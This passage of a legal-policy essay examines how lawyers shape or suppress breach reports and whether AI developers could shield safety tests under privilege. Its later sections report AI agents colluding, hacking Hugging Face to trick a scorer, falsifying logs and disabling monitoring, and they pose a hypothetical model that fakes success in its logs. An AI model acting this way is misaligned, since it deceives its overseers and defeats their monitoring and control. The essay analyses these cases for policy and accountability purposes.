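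The judge in the Capital One case suggested that companies could protect legal work by using different vendors or separate investigation teams, and he was not persuaded that his ruling would discourage useful reports. Nine days after the Clark Hill decision, lawyers Jennings and Johnson (2021) published their own advice in *3 Ways To Shield Cyber Reports After Clark Hill Breach Ruling*.

### Investigations without a written report

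Schwarcz and colleagues draw on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes each, held between 2020 and 2022. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, lists the interviewees as 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The researchers concentrated on firms that handle many breaches. Among firms that had relationships with more than two cyber insurers, they reached 70 percent of the law firms and 65 percent of the investigation firms.

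Researchers asked 23 of the lawyers in detail about the advice they give. None always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups".

Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling for the decline in written reports. One said that about three-quarters of his cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. Another said that opponents fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them "I'm sorry, we don't have one". Without a report, a company also has less to hand over if a court rejects its claim of privilege.

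Lawyers were more willing to allow a written report when the company had strong defences or when nobody outside it had been affected. They avoided one when the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. A collection of these reports would therefore give too favourable a picture of how companies lose data.

When investigators did write reports, lawyers shaped the text. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of recommendations, because if a report lists nine repairs and the company makes three, a plaintiff in the next lawsuit can point to the other six.

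The lawyers had reasonable answers to some of these complaints. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive assumed the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, until timestamps showed the breach was older. Some security firms also pad their reports with standard recommendations to sell more services. Many lawyers thought they could pass on the useful advice by telephone or in a memo of their own.

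Investigators doubted that giving advice only orally worked. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block. The employee who hears the advice may also leave before the company carries it out. Investigators said that lawyers sometimes garbled technical advice or left parts of it out, and a few lawyers agreed that spoken advice was not enough.

### How lawyers ran the investigations

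Nearly every lawyer told clients to make the law firm a party to the investigators' contract. Many also preferred to hire a security company that had never worked for the client, because Capital One's earlier contract with Mandiant had counted against it. A new company may be more willing to find fault with the previous company's work, but it has to learn the client's systems while the attackers may still be inside them.

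Most lawyers limited important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Employees who knew the systems best might join a call, supply a fact and then have to leave. At the strictest firms, a lawyer had to be copied on every email. One investigator said requests for information went through so many people that evidence sometimes disappeared before he could collect it.

Investigators rarely pushed back, partly because they depended on the law firms for work. Insurers often send a customer who reports a breach straight to a lawyer, who then helps choose the investigator. One investigator said he was generally "a lot more afraid of the lawyers than the client".

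Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger of lawsuits to protect this business. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and the firms most committed to confidentiality tended to handle smaller incidents, which are less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits. Their suspicion is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it. Insurers pay for lawsuits as well as investigations, so they have their own reason to prefer cautious lawyers.

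### Lessons that did not reach anyone else

The lack of reports hurt the companies' own technical staff. Without an outside expert's written recommendations, an IT director has a harder time persuading senior managers to pay for better defences, and nobody can easily check later whether the company made the repairs.

Insurers almost never received written findings about the breaches they paid for. Lawyers feared that sharing a report would waive privilege, although no court had squarely decided whether giving one to a cyber insurer would do so. Some lawyers showed insurers slides but didn't let anyone photograph them. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one insurer rewrote its model for pricing ransomware risk. The underwriter admitted that the new model came from personal understanding and "not from real data".

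Government agencies had mixed success getting information from companies. One regulator could usually question a company's lawyers and IT staff by telephone, and said this was often enough to decide whether the company had broken the law. The same regulator had almost stopped asking for reports because so few existed. A state insurance regulator got more information because it could threaten to revoke a company's licence.

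These accounts show how a lawyer's precautions can deprive other people of information, but not how often this leads to another breach. The researchers say that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. They did not speak to companies' general counsels, who might have described benefits that investigators never see. They sent a summary to everyone they had interviewed and received mostly positive comments, so their description of the work is probably accurate, but the work's effect on security remains unmeasured.

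### Would stronger privilege make investigators more candid?

The interviews partly support the defenders of privilege. Lawyers who trusted the protection less after the Capital One ruling allowed fewer written reports, as the defenders would predict. If privilege were more reliable, lawyers might allow some of those reports again.

But the same lawyers restricted who could read a report partly to win the privilege. Under the current rules, a company that wants its investigators to write frankly may have to keep their work from the employees who need it. More certainty about whether a report is protected would not solve that problem if protection still depended on a lawyer being in charge.

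The evidence from before a breach is less favourable to defenders of privilege. Companies test their defences by hiring people to attack them and by rehearsing their emergency response, but courts rarely protect this work. When the health insurer Premera claimed privilege for its security audits of 2013 and 2014, a judge rejected the claim because the audits were normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them. If companies looked for weaknesses only under legal protection, they would do little testing of this kind. Most of the people interviewed thought the lack of privilege had little effect, because the value of preventing a breach far outweighed the risk that a plaintiff would use the results.

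Lawyers softened some of these assessments. One asked a security firm to leave an unfavorable assessment in draft, and another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". A few lawyers worried that weak protection might deter some clients from testing. The study may understate this effect, because companies that decided not to test are the hardest to find through interviews with people who sell tests.

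Testing a company's defences is more like product research than a breach investigation is, because the company can choose not to do either. But the comparison is imperfect. A company that finds a hole in its own network protects itself from theft and lost business, whereas the maker of a running app may find an injury that affects only its users. The security results therefore apply best to research that a company needs for its own purposes, which was also the research that continued under weaker secrecy in the worked example.

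The findings about unwritten reports apply more directly to internal risk research. A lawyer who fears a list of unadopted repairs to a network has the same reason to fear a list of unadopted changes to a product. But after a breach, the plaintiff can often get server logs and network diagrams, from which another expert can reconstruct much of what happened. If a company stops a survey of its users, there may be no similar records.

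### Laws that protect the analysis and leave the records open

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping confidentiality through a privilege that would begin when a breach occurs, whether or not the company hires a lawyer. It would cover discussions among the company's own technical staff, and the company could share its findings with insurers or regulators without losing the protection. In return, companies that suffered serious breaches would have to disclose specific evidence about them. In one version, automated tools would preserve server logs and copies of disks for plaintiffs, separately from the company's own investigation.

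They would not extend the privilege to work done before a breach, because they found little evidence that companies needed it for that work. A privilege that broad could also tempt companies to bring consultants into routine monitoring just to hide the results.

In American health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports of errors and near misses to specialist bodies called patient safety organisations, which look for patterns and suggest improvements. The law protects reports and analyses prepared for this purpose, whether or not a lawyer is involved. It does not protect the patient's medical record, billing information or other original records, even if the hospital puts copies into the reporting system.

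Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. Her hospital's analysis may conclude that two vials looked alike and that the ward was short of staff. The patient's lawyer ordinarily cannot obtain that analysis, but can get the chart showing the dose, question the nurse under oath and hire an expert to explain the error. The hospital must still make any report that another law requires. This requirement has caused disputes, because a hospital may put a state-required report into the protected system and then claim it is privileged.

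Similarly, state privileges for environmental audits typically protect the audit report, but not measurements the law requires the company to take or facts inspectors discover for themselves. If a factory checks its waste pipes and finds a leak, the audit report may be privileged, but the regulator can still see the pollution readings the factory is required to take.

Legislators accepted the argument for confidentiality when they passed these laws, but that does not show that people investigate more frankly under them. Reports to patient safety organisations could rise because staff had become more candid, because more errors had occurred, or because reporting had become easier. For environmental audits, Arlen and Kraakman's doubts rest on an analysis of incentives, not a count of audits. Such a count would have to separate the effect of privilege from that of immunity, since some states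 offered both, and allow for differences in how strictly the states enforced their rules.

Both kinds of law depend on somebody keeping the original records. Hospitals must keep charts whether or not they study their mistakes, and many factories must measure what they discharge. The running-app company has usage logs, but it would not know that 6 percent of its users had aggravated an injury unless it asked them. If a statute protected the whole survey and left only the company's ordinary records open, the injured runner would gain little. A similar law for product research would need to treat the questionnaire and the raw answers as original records, and protect only the company's discussion of what the answers meant.

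### Everyday advice about writing and copying lawyers

Companies also try to control what employees write when no investigation is under way. The guide to avoiding the "internal document from hell," which the Chamber of Commerce cited in support of Meta, was published by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers. The breach lawyer who banned adjectives gave a stricter version of the guide's advice against loose wording.

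The guide is good evidence that lawyers regard this kind of coaching as ordinary, but not of how employees respond to it. An engineer told not to write "negligence" might describe the fault more precisely, which would improve the document, or might leave the fault out. Coaching could likewise improve or weaken a report on product harms.

In a 2022 court filing in its monopoly case over internet search, the US Justice Department said that Google had taught employees to add a lawyer to sensitive business emails, mark them as privileged and include a request for legal advice. The department pointed to messages in which the request was generic and the lawyer never replied, and argued that these were business discussions disguised as legal ones. Google answered that it taught its employees about privilege as other American companies do, and the judge declined to punish it over the practice.

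The emails are stronger evidence than a training guide alone, because they show employees using the method. A long run of generic requests with no answers is hard to explain as a search for advice, although a single unanswered request does not prove that the request was false, since lawyers ignore genuine questions too. The department made its accusation as an opponent in a lawsuit, and the accusation concerned competition and business deals, not studies of whether a product hurt people.

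Copying a lawyer on research about product harm would be just as easy. It would also do less damage than the breach lawyers' instruction to write nothing down, because the researcher and her colleagues would still have the results.

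## Whether AI developers could adopt these practices

AI developers look for dangerous behaviour in their models by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. Testers may try to trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, or give it a task that might lead it to lie. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, by the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, explains how a company could bring such tests under attorney-client privilege.

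One concern is that thorough red teaming leaves "a considerable paper trail" for opponents to use. An AI developer could follow Target's example after its data breach and run two sets of tests. Engineers would test how well the model works, and lawyers would direct a separate team and vendor to test for legal risks. That vendor's contract would state that its work supports legal advice, and only employees who deal with those legal risks would see the results.

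The three lawyers warned that routine testing does not qualify for privilege, and that involving lawyers in tests that raise no concrete legal question may weaken later claims. The facts testers learn also stay open to discovery. When the lawyers wrote, no court had ruled on privilege for red teaming, and they offered "no guarantees".

Their examples raise obvious legal questions, such as whether a model copies protected text or whether a hiring tool discriminates. A test of whether a model deceives its evaluators is less clearly tied to any particular law. A developer also needs such a test for its own purposes, because deception would make the model's other test results less reliable. That need would make privilege hard to claim under the primary-purpose test. New safety laws may help the developer somewhat, since its lawyers can now say they needed the result to decide whether to report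 it to the state.

Eichen and colleagues think it safest to show regulators and the public nothing or as little as possible from privileged red teaming, because a partial disclosure can waive privilege over the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the major AI developers' practice of publishing system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results. A company that put its safety tests under privilege would have to leave them out of the system card or risk losing the protection.

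### Privilege rulings in copyright cases

The main rulings on AI developers' privilege claims so far come from copyright lawsuits over how companies obtained their training data, so they bear only indirectly on research into harm.

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. The company made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted them in mid-2022. Writers who later sued OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets. In March 2024 the company's lawyers told them it was "due to their non-use". In January 2025 an in-house lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's lawyers told him to answer no more questions about it. The company tried to withdraw the "non-use" explanation in June 2025, and then told the writers it did not believe there were any non-privileged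 reasons for the deletion.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over most of the Slack messages and emails the plaintiffs had requested, because they were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). In November 2025 she also held that OpenAI had waived privilege over its lawyers' messages about deleting allegedly pirated books. She rejected the crime-fraud argument, reasoning that advice about deleting the books came after the alleged piracy and so could not have furthered it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again* (2025) still calls her order "cold comfort" to OpenAI.

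In *Opinion & Order*, the district judge, Stein (2026), set aside the waiver. The "non-use" explanation had not revealed any legal advice, so it could not waive the privilege. He thought OpenAI had been wrong to stop its witness from answering a question about non-privileged facts, but not wrong enough to lose the privilege. However, OpenAI had to promise not to argue at trial that it had believed its conduct was lawful, because that argument would have given the other side access to its lawyers' advice.

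A developer that cancelled a safety test could try the same approach. It could say that the test was a low priority and withhold its lawyers' messages about the cancellation. An opponent could still ask about facts that aren't privileged, but there might be few of them if employees had discussed the decision only with lawyers. *In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a filing by the writers suing OpenAI, accuses the company of abusing privilege to hide its full reasons. However, OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the writers, who say these are incomplete.

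In a copyright case against Meta, a federal magistrate judge privately read a document to which several employees had added entries. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025) protects the lawyers' entries but not those of an employee who was carrying out a compliance policy, even though his first entry had changed the document's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW". If an AI developer tracks its safety tests in a similar shared record, a judge could likewise protect the lawyers' comments but not the engineers' results.

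Another line of cases could help developers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, lawyers for a group of writers had tested ChatGPT before suing. A magistrate judge ordered them to disclose their account settings and the tests they had not relied on. The district judge reversed the order in August 2024, holding that this material was opinion work product, which courts protect most strongly (Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025)). She reasoned that the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions", according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026). In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, the court relied on that decision when Anthropic asked for music publishers' undisclosed prompts.

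AI companies lost both disputes, but they could now use the rule themselves. If a developer's lawyers wrote prompts to prepare for a lawsuit and the model behaved badly, the company could withhold the prompts and the results as opinion work product. The rule would not cover tests the company ran to decide whether to release the model. The rule is also less fair when a developer uses it, because a plaintiff cannot test a model that the developer never released. OpenAI could run its own tests on ChatGPT, even if it could not repeat the writers' tests exactly.

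### Whether developers already shield safety research

There appears to be no public case of an AI developer running safety research through lawyers to keep it privileged. That is only weak evidence that no developer does it, because the tobacco industry's lawyers worked this way for decades before outsiders saw their memos. Most of the court records available so far also come from copyright disputes with OpenAI, in which nobody asked for safety research.

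Some lawsuits against OpenAI make related allegations. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months after OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that complaints filed in September accuse the company's global affairs team of overruling safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI says this is false. Even if true, the reported allegation concerns a decision about one user rather than internal research, and it is about public relations staff rather than lawyers.

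State investigators have complained more directly about withheld information. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked another company. California's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

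According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and the 80 alleged losses of control were not necessarily all successful attacks. News reports of the lawsuit do not mention a privilege claim, so the company may have had other reasons for withholding the details. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

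In August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about any unauthorised access by the company's models that July. The subpoena asks for the names of employees who raised safety concerns. It also requires a searchable privilege log and a sworn statement that the company has concealed nothing, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. With the names, investigators would know whom to question about research they cannot see. But OpenAI would have to compile the list, so its managers would also learn who had complained.

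### What OpenAI let outsiders publish about the July attack

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two reports.

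In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence that agents had also falsified the record of their own actions, although the researchers saw only small tests of the technique.

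A lawyer worried about lawsuits would have good reason to keep such findings quiet. OpenAI made another damaging admission in its report, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California now alleges that the company ignored obvious signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

The terms of the outside investigation were still restrictive. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. These did not include how well the company's safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was adequate, or whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

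OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The private version quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

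The report also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A commenter there objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested requiring such investigations after serious incidents.

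The two reports are good evidence that a developer can publish embarrassing findings about deception without revealing everything about its models. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a bad result that nobody outside knew about. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, so staying silent was not a realistic option. The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 is more relevant to that question, if California's figures are right.

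OpenAI has also published unwelcome findings since then. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both while several states were suing it, so lawsuits have not stopped it from releasing some of its risk research. But California's use of these findings in its complaint shows why a lawyer might advise against publishing the next report.

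### One deception test, handled in four ways

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that does office work without supervision. A researcher gives it 2,000 tasks, some of them impossible, and asks it to report whether it completed each one. In 80 runs (4 percent), the model fails and edits its log to make the failure look like a success. Its written reasoning mentions that the evaluators will read the log. A year after release, the model falsely tells a customer that it has backed up a database. The customer loses her records and sues.

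| How the company handles the test | Who can act on the result | What the customer can probably obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it openly | Engineers, the release team and customers | The report, the transcripts and testimony |
| Runs it under counsel | Whoever the lawyers choose to tell | Testimony about the behaviour, and the report if a judge considers the test routine |
| Confines it to a few staff | The small group that has access | The same documents as in an open test, but fewer witnesses |
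| Never runs it | Nobody | No old result, but perhaps a new test of the same model |

If the company runs the test openly, the release team can delay the model until engineers fix it, and the system card can report the 4 percent result. The customer can then easily prove that the company knew, but publishing the result may also help the company's defence, because the company can answer that it warned her.

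A lawyer could instead hire outside testers to advise on whether releasing the model would lead to legal claims. But the release team would need the 4 percent figure to make a business decision, and giving it to them would weaken the case for privilege. The cybersecurity interviews showed the same conflict between protecting a report and letting engineers use it.

Running two separate tests does not really solve this problem. If the engineers' test is as thorough as the lawyers', it will find the same deception, and the customer can obtain that result. The company can keep a finding from the lawyers' test secret only if the engineers' test misses it. A company that followed this approach could end up testing carefully in private and reporting only a superficial test in its system card.

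Confining the result to a few people creates no legal privilege, but it is easier to justify. The transcripts may reveal how to get past the company's monitoring, which would help attackers. If the transcripts reached the internet, later models might also learn from them how the test works. These are good reasons to restrict the transcripts, but not to hide the 4 percent figure from the release team. Wijk and colleagues left out some details that OpenAI wanted to protect, but still published how often agents had falsified their records.

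Restricting access can also limit what other employees discover. A team building a coding tool on the same model may see it report success on a failed task and assume this is an ordinary bug. If they had known about the deception test, they might have checked the log.

If nobody runs the test, the company can truthfully tell the customer that it knew of no such deception. But the customer, unlike the injured runner, may be able to have the test run later. Her expert could give the same 2,000 tasks to the same model if the company has kept a copy and the court grants access. Outside researchers can also test a released model without the company's permission. An AI developer therefore gains less from ignorance than the chemical manufacturers that Wagner studied.

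A later test can show what the model does, but not what the company knew when it released the model. The result may also differ if the company has changed the software around the model. If a model never leaves the company, outsiders may be unable to repeat any tests. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model that mainly drove the July attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

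### Why a secret test would be hard to keep, and why a company might try

A developer facing many lawsuits has a strong motive to keep bad results private. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT when California filed its complaint. Such a company can truthfully say that it expects litigation, but to claim work-product protection for deception tests, it would still have to explain why it would not have run them without that expectation.

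If only a handful of researchers can run the test, the company may hardly need a formal restriction to keep the result secret. But if the test shows that a model falsifies logs, that affects security, product design and the decision to release, so a company that takes the result seriously will have to tell more people.

AI tests also leave unusually detailed records, which can include each run's prompt, the model's reasoning, the commands it issued and its final answer. Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) explains that courts generally treat prompts and outputs like other electronic records. In the New York copyright litigation, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and the district judge upheld her order over the company's objection that it would have to keep billions of conversations. The order covered users' chats, but a court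 could apply the same duty to relevant safety-test logs.

A California judge was similarly firm about secrecy in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. In December 2026 she refused to seal most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Her ruling concerned the public's right to see court records, not privilege.

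But a plaintiff who obtains the logs still has to make sense of them. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used $400,000 of computing, which would be more than many customers could afford. The July attack also showed that the model under test may tamper with the record, a problem that older companies did not have.

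System cards give a company a reason to run safety tests and give outsiders claims to check against later evidence. If a company writes in a card that its model reported its work honestly, and a leaked transcript shows otherwise, the company could look dishonest as well as careless. But system cards normally describe released models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that drove the July attack as an internal prototype "not intended for release". A developer could therefore publish a careful card for every product and still disclose little about its most dangerous experiments.

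Outside evaluators may find the deception on their own if the company lets them test the model before release, but their independence is limited because the company decides whether to invite them again. Employees are harder to control because researchers often move between AI companies, and California generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A former employee must still keep trade secrets, but she may notice that a system card omits a test she remembers, and a court can order her to testify.

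Involving lawyers would probably do little to shield tests that inform a release. A developer that wanted to avoid damaging evidence would have more success restricting access, writing vague conclusions or not testing internal models thoroughly.

### What current law requires developers to reveal

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries partly fill the gap left by system cards, but a company can write one without attaching the test results.

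SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count as one, but only if the behaviour reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. The developer in the example probably would not have to report its 80 falsified logs, because the researcher set out to tempt the model. The exclusion is sensible, since a duty to report every successful test of this kind would discourage developers from running them, but it also lets developers keep some of the most useful early warnings private.

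SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people within the company. The few employees with access to a restricted test would often qualify. An engineer from another team who came across the result might not be protected, and a researcher who gave it to a newspaper would not be. This protection does not cancel the company's privilege, so handing over a lawyer's memo may start a dispute about whether the state can use it.

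Illinois will require audits from 2028. The audits will reveal more if auditors can read tests that a company calls privileged, and if they compare the company's summaries with the original transcripts.

In-house lawyers offer companies less protection in EU competition investigations. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that communications with them are not privileged when the European Commission conducts such an investigation, because a lawyer employed by the company is not independent enough. The Commission can also demand documents from developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Judges might apply the same reasoning to those demands, but that is uncertain because *Akzo* was about competition law. A developer could avoid the problem by hiring European lawyers from outside the company for sensitive tests, although that would not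 make a routine test privileged.

### Safeguards, and the objection to each

The simplest safeguard is for a developer to keep the plan for each important test, the transcripts, every draft of the report, and a copy of the model with the software needed to run it. The magistrate judge in the Meta litigation protected lawyers' advice on the condition that earlier drafts survived, and this practice would preserve those drafts. The developer would have to store the logs where the model could not change them. However, a thief could steal a stored copy of a dangerous model, and transcripts may contain private data. A company could reduce these risks by keeping only the models it releases or uses widely, for a fixed number of years, but some experimental models would then be impossible to retest.

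Registering tests in advance would leave a record of studies that a company later stops or redirects. Before running a test, researchers would send an outside body the question and the method, then later add the result or the reason for stopping. The customer in the example could then learn that the company had planned a deception test and cancelled it, even if the lawyers' messages about the cancellation stayed privileged. AI researchers would object that they run many quick experiments and that paperwork for each would discourage them from following up a suspicion. Future models could also learn about the tests from a public register. A confidential register limited to tests that inform release decisions would avoid most of these problems, but it would miss a test that nobody proposed. Only a required minimum set of tests would catch that omission, and some companies would then run only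 the required tests.

Outside evaluators could be more useful if they were free to publish. The company could ask them to remove details that would help an attacker, but someone other than the company would decide disputes. Developers would object that evaluators might expose trade secrets, and might invite fewer of them. Wijk and colleagues admit that this possibility affected their drafting, which suggests that the concern is realistic. A law requiring access after serious incidents would stop companies from choosing whether to let evaluators in, but it might be slower. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood nine days after discovering that its agents were responsible, and a government body might need longer to find people who could understand the transcripts.

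Legislators could also let developers show a privileged test to a safety regulator without waiving privilege. This would remove the reason Eichen and colleagues give for telling regulators as little as possible. But injured customers would still not see the test, and the company might tell a jury that the regulator had known about the problem and allowed the release. A fairer version would divide the material as the patient-safety law does, protecting the lawyers' analysis but not the prompts and transcripts. The company's lawyers could then advise it frankly about the 80 falsified logs, and the customer could still see from the transcripts how many there were.
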